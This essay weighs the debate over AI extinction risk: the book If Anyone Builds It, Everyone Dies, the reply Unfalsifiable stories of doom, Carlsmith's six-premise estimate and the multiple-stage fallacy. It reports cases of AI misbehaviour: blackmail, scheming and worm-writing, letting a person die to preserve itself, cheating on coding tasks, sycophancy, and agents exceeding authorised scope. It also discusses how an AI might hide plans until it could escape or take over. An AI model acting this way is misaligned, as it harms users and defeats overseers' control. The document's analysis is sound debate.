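In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour. They support this with the comparison to evolution and ice cream that Soares had used in 2018. They expect such an AI, once it is more powerful than humans, to kill them as a side effect of getting what it wants.

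Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published their answer, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, on 25 November 2025. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating software engineering and eventually wants to "enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy". They would lose a great deal if governments did what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. They begin by reporting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

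"Unfalsifiable stories of doom" first criticizes how much of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is fiction. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable. The chapter meant to show why AIs will turn out misaligned has a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens looking down at the Earth, over 1,400 words about an invented company, Galvanic, and its AI, Mink, and almost no research on real systems. The essay asks for a theory backed by evidence, and accepts that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. The book's theory is about how training works, and companies train AIs every day, so the essay argues that it should have consequences for the AIs that exist now. If it has consequences only for superintelligence, the essay calls it "functionally unfalsifiable".

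S.K., who responded to the essay line by line on LessWrong, called Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an "unfortunate quirk" that makes his arguments look worse than they are. To show the arguments underneath, S.K. summarized each chapter of the book in a few sentences. One summary says that an AI's goals will match, at best, what training reinforced, not what the developers intended. This is a good answer to the complaint that the book is too vague to dispute, but it doesn't answer the complaint about evidence, because the restated premises still need support.

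### Alien drives and human drives

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence in the book's online supplement. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they accept that modern AIs are helpful to most people most of the time. But they argue that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both behave this way in ordinary conditions, so telling the two apart requires looking at unusual cases.

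Yudkowsky and Soares list six examples of AI misbehavior. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote computer worms. In a scenario that Anthropic made up, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic rants and called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT began flattering users after an update, and chatbots have driven some users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is what one would expect if AIs have "alien drives", and not if it were easy to make them nice.

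Barnett and colleagues reply that people show all six behaviours too. They point out that people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a person. They conclude that the behaviours fit a "human drives" theory better, and add that they are rare.

The six aren't separate pieces of evidence, since they come from a handful of companies that train models in similar ways. If they were separate, and each was as strong as the one in the example above, together they would raise a 20% probability to 34%. It is also hard to say which of the two labels they favour. Saying that AIs have human drives rules out very little, because people have done almost everything on any list of bad behaviour, and many kind things too. Barnett and colleagues don't say what an AI would have to do for them to give up that label.

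S.K. offered odder cases. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post its messages on Reddit, and Claude models talking to each other drifted into what people call "spiritual bliss". Telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims was apparently enough to turn it into MechaHitler, and almost no human employee would react that way. These cases are better evidence than the original six that AIs are strange, but a strange AI isn't necessarily murderous. Humanlike AIs wouldn't necessarily be safe either. S.K. pointed out that if AIs have the same drives as people, aligning them might be as hard as it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis.

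A reader of the EA Forum copy of the essay went further and called the question of alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be a disaster. Another reader replied that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. That is true, but the new argument is easier to defend. If we taboo both "alien" and "human", the remaining question is what an AI will do when it has a great deal of power and nobody can correct it.

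### Cookies at the office

Barnett and colleagues think ordinary good behaviour is much stronger evidence than the book allows. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that were not in the training data, and developers keep giving the AIs new tools. Barnett and colleagues say the theory would most naturally predict that AIs plot to kill everyone, but people rarely if ever catch them doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. They add that most of the goals that could produce friendly behaviour would lead to bad outcomes if the AI pursued them hard.

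Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be plotting to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible goals for sharing cookies aren't generous, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues are accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of a fully general counterargument, since the same reasoning could explain away anyone's kindness.

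The accusation is fair to the remark about "most possible goals", which is a counting argument like the ones Belrose and Pope attacked, but less fair to the remark about training. A poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so we can't tell from the cookies which one we are dealing with. We trust the colleague because we know that very few people poison their coworkers. Nobody has a comparable record for AIs that could get away with causing harm. S.K. made the related point that no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so even a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. If so, a lack of attempts was likely under either theory and is little evidence for one over the other.

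Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar problem with their own evidence. A LessWrong commenter who agreed with much of the essay guessed that they would not have changed their minds if none of the six cases had ever happened. If the guess is right, their confidence doesn't rest on those cases. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as allowing "a decent chance" that companies will eventually get chatbots to stop feeding delusions, with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". On this view, continued delusions would support the theory, and an end to them would mean only that the weirdness was hidden, so neither outcome would count against it.

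He could reply that he never meant the fate of that one problem to be a test. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page of the supplement, he and Soares say that training an AI while it is young does little to determine whether it pursues weird things once it matures. Someone who believes this can consistently discount successful patches, but should then be almost as cautious about what a young AI's failures show. The six cases are still good evidence against a company's claim that it already knows how to make AIs nice.

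Some evidence also suggests that training choices matter for this problem. S.K. mentions an August 2025 comparison in which the model least likely to encourage delusions was Kimi K2, whose developers had trained it on checkable tasks and self-criticism instead of on pleasing people. That fits the claim by Barnett and colleagues that developers mostly get what they train for, though it is only one model and one kind of behaviour.

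### Evolution, and the first real try

Barnett and colleagues also attack the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think gradient descent is more like how a person learns. For example, a child brought up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

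One reply under the EA Forum copy was that developers reach all those parameters through a simple scoring rule and a standard update formula, which would both easily fit in DNA. Being able to adjust every number doesn't help much if you don't know what to set the numbers to. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point, that training data leaves open which of many goals a system ends up with, however precise the training procedure is. As for the child, S.K. observed that societies that condemn sex outside marriage have never managed to stop it. These are reasonable objections to relying on fine control, but a good deal of the essay's positive case is unaffected. Today's models follow instructions far better than early ones did, and Barnett and colleagues credit this to OpenAI releasing models, noticing problems and fixing them.

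Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to fail once an AI becomes strong enough that it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals. The methods that engineers tested on weaker systems would then have to work the first time on a strong one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody can run the decisive test in advance, and saying so isn't a trick to avoid one.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, able to resist control only in some circumstances, which would give people time to see problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this objection by comparing AIs to enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, whether they grew quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues answer that since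 dragons don't exist, we can't know whether slow growth would help.

A LessWrong commenter gave a better version of this reply that didn't involve dragons. The commenter argued that however gradual the progress, there will eventually be a first AI that could actually disempower everyone. They accepted that we can learn from weaker systems, but had learned from them that developers never quite get things right. This is a kind of forecast, and so is the opposing view that iteration works. Both sides could have said how often they expected the next generation of models to misbehave, and how badly.

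Some readers rejected the demand for data. One wrote under the EA Forum copy that many arguments about AI risk are logical, not empirical, because the dangerous behaviour won't appear, or will be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. When researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as a toy. Another pointed to what rationalists call "logical rudeness" and said that Yudkowsky had anticipated critics who would accept only one form of evidence. The first reader is right that noting that the future hasn't happened doesn't refute an argument about it. But such an argument still has premises about what training does to neural networks, and people can ask for evidence about those now.

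Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book is closer to theology than science because it deals in idealised, all-powerful beings, parables and a final judgement. They mean chiefly that nobody can test its claims, not just that it sounds religious or is wrong. The label adds little to their complaint about evidence, and taw had already made a similar comparison by grouping the Singularity with prophecies of a new world.

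In another LessWrong exchange, Kokotajlo defended so-called doomers with the cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. Someone who says the fire will kill the dog also predicts that the fire will spread and the room will get hotter. These are real predictions, and they count against anyone who said the fire would go out, but not against someone who agrees that it will spread and thinks the dog will be fine. Similarly, MIRI predicted that AGI was coming when most people thought it wasn't. Kokotajlo complained that once the others came round, they called the rest of MIRI's view unfalsifiable. He thought this was a symmetric weapon, meaning that MIRI could just as well have used it against its critics.

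His opponent wasn't persuaded, and wanted anyone predicting doom, whether by asteroid or by divine wrath, to show some sign beforehand. MIRI deserves credit for anticipating AGI early, but that doesn't show it is right about what AGI will do. Another commenter compared MIRI to physicists who were right to expect the Higgs boson but wrong about some of the theories they had attached to it.

### Who is paid to believe what

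Vasco Grilo crossposted the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 January 2026, and much of the discussion there was about money. One reader found the arguments reasonable but couldn't take them in good faith from people whose business was to speed up automation. Another replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and whose donors would presumably stop giving if the two announced that AI was safe.

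One of the essay's authors answered that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did, but that he had formed them before he had any plan to start an AI company and had argued for them in public since at least 2023. Yudkowsky wrote that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, not through MIRI, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He had already changed MIRI's mission twice, around 2001 when he realised alignment might be a problem, and in the early 2020s when he decided research would not solve it in time.

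Accusing someone of being paid to believe something is a standard example of a fully general counterargument. Barnett and colleagues' financial interest gives readers a reason to check whether they quote the book fairly, but it doesn't affect whether Mink and Galvanic are evidence.

Grilo tried to turn the dispute into a bet. He put the chance that one AI would become more powerful than everyone else combined within ten years below 0.001%. A reader with much shorter timelines pointed out the usual difficulty that money would be worthless to him after the event he expected, so he would have to be paid first. Grilo calculated that if his investments grew by 7.5% a year, they would be worth 1.92 times as much after nine years. Allowing for a 25% chance that the reader never paid, he needed 2.56 times his stake to break even. They then discussed a version in which Grilo would pay $1,000 immediately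 and, if he won, receive $2,000 at the end of 2034, increased in line with global share prices. The reader liked the idea but put off deciding, and Grilo offered to raise the stake to as much as $10,000.

Such a bet would have tested less than it seems, because the reader had described the event he was betting on as either everyone being dead or infinite abundance. If AI made everybody rich by 2034, he would win, and so would Barnett and colleagues.

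### Agents outside their authorised scope

Several times in 2026, AI agents acted beyond what their developers had authorised. The book and the essay both came out before these incidents, which could have served as the kind of test that Barnett and colleagues wanted if either side had said what to expect. Their essay names flattery and reward hacking as examples of the most plausible future risks, because existing systems already do these things, but it doesn't forecast the incidents. The book's supplement includes a closer precedent, the model that schemed and wrote worms, in its list of six things models have done, but the list doesn't forecast what models will do next or how often.

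Both sides' 2025 writings fit the incidents anyway. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, an agent that exceeds its instructions is another unusual case in which an AI's real drives show. Barnett and colleagues could point out that they had expected a middle stage in which AIs sometimes escape control and people notice and respond, and that employees exceed their authority too. So the likelihood ratio between the two views is probably close to the 0.9 to 0.8 in the example.

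The incidents are stronger evidence against the view that it is easy to make AIs obedient. They also bear on S.K.'s remark that AIs might not try anything until they know they can escape or take over. An AI waiting for that chance would avoid overstepping in ways that people could discover, so an agent that oversteps detectably looks more like a system pushing too hard at a task. The incidents don't rule out a patient plotter elsewhere, since it would leave no such trace.

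It would not have been enough for Yudkowsky to predict that AIs would do things their developers didn't intend, either, because anyone who had read earlier machine learning papers could have made the same prediction. A reader of the EA Forum copy traced the observation to research that was independent of MIRI. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for steering towards a goal but not penalised for steering away, so it rode in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along the same straight stretch.

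A more useful forecast would cover what happens after developers respond to the incidents. If Barnett and colleagues are right about iteration, agents should overstep less often or less seriously as developers fix the causes, even as the agents become more capable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the fixes should work in familiar conditions but fail in new ones, and the failures should get worse as the agents become more capable. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and who counts them, since a company that looks harder will find more.

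## Multiplying the steps to catastrophe, 2021 to 2026

People who can't test a prediction of doom as a whole can still break it into smaller claims and judge each one. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) set out six premises that together lead to catastrophe by 2070, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5%. Yudkowsky had already warned that this procedure can make almost anything look improbable, and called the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". If that label fits every argument that has steps, it is a fully general counterargument, so Carlsmith's critics had to show what was wrong with his particular steps.

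### Six premises

Carlsmith's report is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which are AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

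1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%. The other 20% is mainly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the work instead.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
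5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%. A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, so he thought there was a long way to go from there.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. He published the numbers to make disagreement easier, and warned people not to rely on them too heavily. His estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he put in the lowest and highest figures he found plausible, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

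Modest changes to the premises are enough to move the total that far. If we raise each of them by ten percentage points, and stop the last one at 100%, we get

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 0.127

That is two and a half times the original figure. Lowering each premise's probability by ten points gives 1.6%. Someone who slightly underestimates all six probabilities can therefore end up with a figure that is far too low without making a noticeable mistake.

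Carlsmith saw this danger and listed three ways it could arise. People may find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true. If they are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, the total may depend on how many premises there are. And the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. As a partial check, he redid the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is less reassuring than it looks, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between the two versions.

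### Six coin flips

The standard example of the fallacy is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that Donald Trump would have to pass through six stages to win the Republican nomination, from a "Free-for-all" to an "Endgame". According to the reference entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most a 2% chance overall (0.5⁶ is about 1.6%). By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

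Silver's multiplication is correct only if Trump still has a 50% chance of passing a late stage after he has passed the early ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance he is a weak one, who passes each stage 40% of the time. Before anyone votes, his chance of passing any given stage is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. But every stage he passes is evidence that he is strong, so his chances at the six stages, given that he has passed all the earlier ones, are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. These multiply to 11%, seven times the result of multiplying six 50% chances.

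Silver certainly knew to use conditional probabilities. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* suggests that people who know the rule still change their minds too little when they only imagine a surprise, compared with when it happens. Studying overconfidence can make this worse. The markets' 75% in March corresponded to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention, and a forecaster who has read that people's 90% predictions often fail may hesitate to write 90%.

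The chain can also leave out other routes to the outcome. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass the sixth. Counting the sixth stage as another 50% chance needlessly halved his estimated chances.

According to the entry, Silver may not have been wrong to give Trump a low probability in advance. In the invented example the correct probability is 11%, so a Trump victory would still have been a surprise. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) also called the six-stage theory a wrong path for Silver's site FiveThirtyEight, but in a passage about keeping one's biases out of the analysis rather than about the arithmetic. Yudkowsky drew a much broader lesson, saying he had never used this style of reasoning and calling it "a doomed methodology".

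Yudkowsky's other example was a post by Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the chances of the steps needed for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had made each guess conditional on the earlier steps, and wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed the footnote that explained this. He had considered only one route, scanning the brain and running it on a computer, because he gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance. He said he wanted cryonics to work and had not been looking for reasons to reject it, and that he had decided beforehand what probability would be enough for him to sign up. He admitted that in an earlier version his "other" categories had added up to a 75% chance of failure.

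Kaufman also thought two examples were too few to condemn a method. Companies routinely estimate how many people will complete a process by multiplying the share who get through each step, and he said this works a lot better than guessing the total. But companies can count their customers at every step, and nobody has such counts for cryonics or APS systems, so the success of the companies' estimates is weak evidence about Carlsmith's.

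### "Something rude"

When Carlsmith shared a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought the 5% was so low that the reasoning must have gone wrong, and guessed that the cause was the multiple-stage fallacy. The commenter also raised an objection to his own argument. A person can study an urn holding balls of seventeen colours for months and still be about 95% sure that the next ball won't be magenta, so a low probability after long study isn't suspicious in itself. He also worried that there was "possibly something rude" about telling the writer of a careful analysis that the conclusion was just too wrong, without offering an equally detailed analysis or attacking particular premises.

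He was right to worry, though an implausible conclusion can be a good reason to recheck the premises. Someone with strong separate reasons to think doom likely can infer from a product of 5% that at least one of the six numbers is too low. He can't infer which one, and the argument won't persuade anyone who lacks those reasons. The commenter's main reason was his belief that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk of a permanent, drastic loss above 10%. Another participant offered to bet against this. Carlsmith answered that he had consulted several such specialists, and that the field selects strongly for people who are already worried.

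Carlsmith then asked the commenter to describe cases in which a premise was false and AIs took over anyway, and to say how likely they were. He could think of a few himself, such as people building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to build it. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, the total risk would double to about 10%.

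He also predicted that people who disagreed a lot with his total would disagree with his premises, and that few would object only to the multiplication.

One critic, Soares (2021), tested this in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He first assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of the three-premise version, which makes catastrophe 77% likely. He guessed that his quick numbers for the six-premise version would give a lower total, and they gave 69%.

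| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.31 |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Much harder to build safe ones | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| Over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.46 |
| Humanity loses power for good | 40% | 95% | 2.38 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| All six | 5% | 69% | 13.4 |

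Using six premises instead of three lowered Soares's estimate by 8 points, but he and Carlsmith were 64 points apart. Most of that gap comes from the premises about how hard alignment is and whether humanity would lose power. Soares compared hoping that alignment wouldn't be very hard to hoping that one's code won't have bugs. He also expected the world to waste any warning it got, as he thought it was doing with the pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic a fairly compelling example, but pointed to how strongly people had reacted to much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Splitting the argument into steps showed them where they disagreed, even if the total was unreliable.

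Soares still believed that the format had distorted Carlsmith's answers. He said that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. This is only weak evidence of distortion, because such a wide range also includes many estimates that people might reach for good reasons.

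He had a better argument about how the steps are connected. The future often surprises people, so if somebody correctly predicts the first one or two stages, they probably understand something about the process, and the later stages should look much more likely. Carlsmith agreed, and was already considering a higher probability of humanity losing power, because the worlds in which AIs do a trillion dollars of damage are often worlds in which they can go further. Carlsmith saw less connection between the other premises. For example, how easy alignment is seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives. The best link he could think of was that "Eliezer is right about stuff", since each premise that came true would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's whole view.

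### Survival has steps too

Soares then used the method to argue for the opposite conclusion. He supposed that humanity would be alive in 2070 only if it had at least twenty years to prepare, the alignment problem turned out to be pretty easy, and researchers dealt with it competently. Someone trying to sound modest might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, though he said these were not his own numbers, and survival would then be only 22.5% likely. He argued that multiplying modest-sounding estimates makes any outcome look improbable if it is given a long list of requirements, and that Carlsmith had written such a list only for catastrophe.

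Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, and put its probability at about 95%. Soares replied that this didn't help, because in that version catastrophe is avoided if any one of its premises is false, so even a modest chance of each being false pushes the probability of survival towards 100%. He thought the useful comparison was between everything catastrophe requires and everything survival requires.

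Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted the argument's assumption that survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might get less than twenty years and still survive. Suppose it is sure to survive if all three conditions hold, and has a 30% chance if any of them fails. With the modest numbers above, its chance of survival is 22.5% + 0.775 × 30%, or about 46%. Leaving out the other routes to survival halves that estimate, just as counting an unnecessary convention fight halved the estimate of Trump's chances.

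A forecaster can't avoid the problem by refusing to list steps either. Carlsmith's example was the prediction that, next New Year's Day, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Judging this as a single event would hide most of the reasons to doubt it. He thought people need "discriminating taste" to see how many separate things an argument requires, which is true but gives two people with different taste no way to settle their disagreement.

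One LessWrong commenter made fun of the charge by coining the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that equations like this one are false:

P(X and Y and Z) = P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Z | X and Y)

The equation is always true, so having several stages can't itself be the mistake. The commenter still thought Yudkowsky and Soares had identified real errors: treating optional stages as required, and failing to imagine oneself in a world where the earlier stages had happened. A critic who finds one of these errors at a particular stage of an argument has made an objection that others can check. It isn't enough to say that the argument multiplies several numbers, because a correct forecast can do that too.

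The charge would also apply to arguments for doom. Another commenter on the draft couldn't think of a case of the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishing a six-step argument with a probability on each step. Carlsmith replied that people can easily read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as a chain of claims: superintelligence will come eventually, its arrival may be fast, the first system would then probably gain a decisive advantage, alignment will be tricky, and misaligned systems seek power. Bostrom attached no numbers to these claims, so readers can't work out how likely he thought the conclusion was, but his argument still depends on them being true.

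Yudkowsky later cited the 5% as an example of how people who want to sound moderate go wrong. In a LessWrong thread, he described Carlsmith as giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Other users pointed out that the 80% was for strong incentives to build systems with all three APS properties, and he accepted the correction. One of them agreed that the report committed the fallacy, because AIs could take over without those incentives, and said they would have given the premise 90% or perhaps 95%.

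Replacing the 80% with 100% raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%. If we also assume that people will certainly be able to build APS systems, the total becomes 9.9%, close to Carlsmith's revised figure. Getting near Soares's 69% requires changing the premises about what happens after people build them.

### The blogger's 2.6%

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog laid out a chain of five stages, each a way doom might not happen. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply. Before publishing it, Harms restated the stages in his own words, and the blogger agreed that he had them right.

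- People might never build AIs that could seize power, even in the very distant future: 10%.
- If they do, ordinary training might make nearly all of these AIs safe: 70%.
- If it doesn't, researchers might invent better methods that work: 70%.
- If they don't, people might catch the AIs doing something frightening, shut them down and ban them until alignment is solved: 60%.
- If none of this happens, the AIs might still be unable to defeat humanity: 20%.

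For doom, all five have to fail:

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the others, and that people can also err the other way by forgetting to multiply. He thought Silver's case was different because passing three stages made Trump very likely to pass the rest, whereas even misaligned AIs that gave no warning would not be certain to kill everyone.

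Harms answered that saying "this is conditioning on the earlier stages" doesn't show that someone has conditioned properly. That is true, but Harms could say it to anyone who claims to be conditioning, since nobody can prove that they have imagined a hypothetical world vividly enough.

Harms objected more specifically to the blogger's remark that, taking "the outside view on each step", many steps were uncertain. He imagined that humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving that year because it sounds reasonable. Doing the same for every year gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Multiplying numbers that merely sound modest can make doom look likely as easily as unlikely. The blogger's "outside view" was also not a reference class forecast, since there are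 no past cases from which to count how often these steps fail.

The two stages about alignment probably need the most adjustment. If ordinary training fails to make AIs safe, one likely reason is that alignment is hard, which would also make better methods less likely to work. If the blogger halved his confidence in better methods for this reason, from 70% to 35%, his overall estimate would rise from 2.6% to 5.6%.

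The blogger and Harms also meant different things by ordinary training. The blogger had called it RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. Harms spent much of his reply on the faults of that method. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong copy of the reply, pointed out that the blogger had used "RLHF" for roughly all current methods. Harms then added a note admitting that much of the section might fall flat. An agreed paraphrase had not revealed the difference, because both versions contained the abbreviation.

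Harms didn't ask the blogger to become as pessimistic as MIRI, and thought nobody should become that confident after reading a single book on a controversial subject. He said that by the blogger's own standards, the estimate should be closer to that of philosopher Toby Ord, who has put the risk at 10%. Small changes would bring it most of the way there. If the probability of each stage going wrong were ten percentage points higher, with the first capped at 100%, the total would be 7.2%.

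Harms's list of missing routes makes a larger difference. Even if most AIs are safe, one hostile AI might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all life. People might lose control gradually, without any single AI seizing power. Or they might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, which would still fit the book's title. The blogger had estimated this kind of misuse separately, putting the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8%. By his own figures, this route outside the chain was three times as likely as the chain, and together they come to a little over 10%.

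## “Isolated demands for rigor”: extinction probabilities in policy

Carlsmith and Soares worked through the same six premises and reached probabilities of 5% and 69%. A government deciding how much to worry about AI might reasonably ask how to use two such different estimates. In 2024 two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of this kind. But governments act on uncertain guesses all the time, so readers of the rationalist canon might suspect an "isolated demand for rigor", a phrase from an essay about stealing cattle.

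### Heraclitus and the ox

The Greek philosopher Heraclitus held that nobody can step into the same river twice. Alexander (2014), in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, quotes the philosopher John Perry, who imagines another Greek claiming as much right to Heraclitus's ox as Heraclitus has, since the animal has changed and is no longer the one he bought. Perry thinks Heraclitus would quickly come up with a less demanding idea of sameness. Alexander then imagines Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West who tells every rancher who catches him that identity doesn't exist, so nobody owns the cows, but who puts the proceeds in a bank and expects the banker to give them back to him.

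Alexander objects only to Heraclitus's selective use of the philosophy, which he applies to other people's cows but not to his own possessions. Alexander would have no objection if Heraclitus lived by it and gave up his possessions, or if he found it profound and went on respecting property like everyone else.

Alexander had accused the journalist Matt Yglesias of making an isolated demand for rigor. Yglesias opposed air strikes meant to prevent a genocide, arguing that the money would do more good preventing malaria. Alexander disputed his numbers, but also pointed out that Yglesias presumably supported many government programmes, such as public television, that would fail the same comparison. Similarly, some conservatives say their taxes shouldn't pay for sex education because they think it immoral, but the same rule would excuse liberals from paying for wars they think immoral.

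His clearest example is an imaginary Science Czar who judges research on the minimum wage. Economists bring him a study showing that it helps, with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong less than one time in twenty. He asks for 0.01. When they reach it five years later, he objects that the study is only correlational. They persuade every country in the world to split in half for a ten-year randomised trial, and he worries that other teams ran the same trial and never published. The Czar then declares the debate settled when someone finds a statistically insignificant hint, in six restaurants in Ohio, that the minimum wage makes things a little worse.

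Each of the Czar's objections is sound, but almost any claim fails if the standard is strict enough. Whoever chooses where to apply the strict standard therefore also chooses which claims survive. The Czar would have rejected the economists' work whatever they found, so his verdict is no evidence about the minimum wage. Checking his objections one at a time won't reveal the problem, which is that he raised no such objections about Ohio.

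Alexander suggests asking whether the other person would apply the same argument to everything else. He doesn't mind when the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts the mathematics behind IQ, because Shalizi is equally strict about everything. He objects to people who talk about the "crime rate", which lumps together arson, theft and property damage, but won't let anyone mention IQ without a perfect statistical proof that it measures one thing.

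We can turn this into a test with three steps.

1. State the standard behind the demand in general terms, without mentioning the disputed claim.
2. Apply it to what the person making the demand believes, and to the option of doing nothing, which also depends on beliefs about what will happen.
3. If those fail too, ask whether a difference in stakes or novelty justifies being stricter with the disputed claim.

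The last step is there because a double standard can be reasonable. Regulators, with good reason, want far more evidence about a new drug than about a new biscuit.

The first step can be harder than it sounds. An early commenter on the essay accused Yudkowsky of applying the scientific method to everything except his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics. Others replied that he applied Bayes' rule to everything and regarded the usual scientific method as a simplified version of it. They had to agree on what his standard was before they could decide whether he was inconsistent.

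### How honest people end up doing it

The rustler and the Czar make isolated demands for rigor to get something they already want. *Divergence causes isolated demands for rigor*, a LessWrong post, suggests that people also do this simply because an idea comes from outside their group. It compares such people to children who tease an unpopular classmate with an insult that would fit most of the class.

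In the post's main example, A has found a molecule that clears brain cancer in all 50 patients who take it. B says that 50 is a small number, so A treats 5,000 people and cures all of them. B then questions the assumptions behind the p-value and asks whether the scans could miss a few remaining cells. He also asks what "cure" means and whether someone born in the next hundred years might have a gene that stops the drug from working. A protests that one could say this about any drug, and B replies that they aren't talking about other drugs.

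The post's author hates alternative medicine but thinks its critics do the same thing. One example is the Bates method, a set of exercises that supposedly improve eyesight. The author accepts that there is no good evidence for it, but critics also object that people who use it might drive without their glasses or neglect proper eye care. But people who rely on glasses can forget them too, or put off surgery that would fix the problem. The author thinks nobody points this out because it would look like defending quacks, so an honest doctor could repeat the weak objections for years without being challenged.

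Something similar could easily happen with AI. An adviser who thinks extinction sounds like science fiction will find objections to a 5% estimate that she has never thought to raise about the other estimates in her briefing papers.

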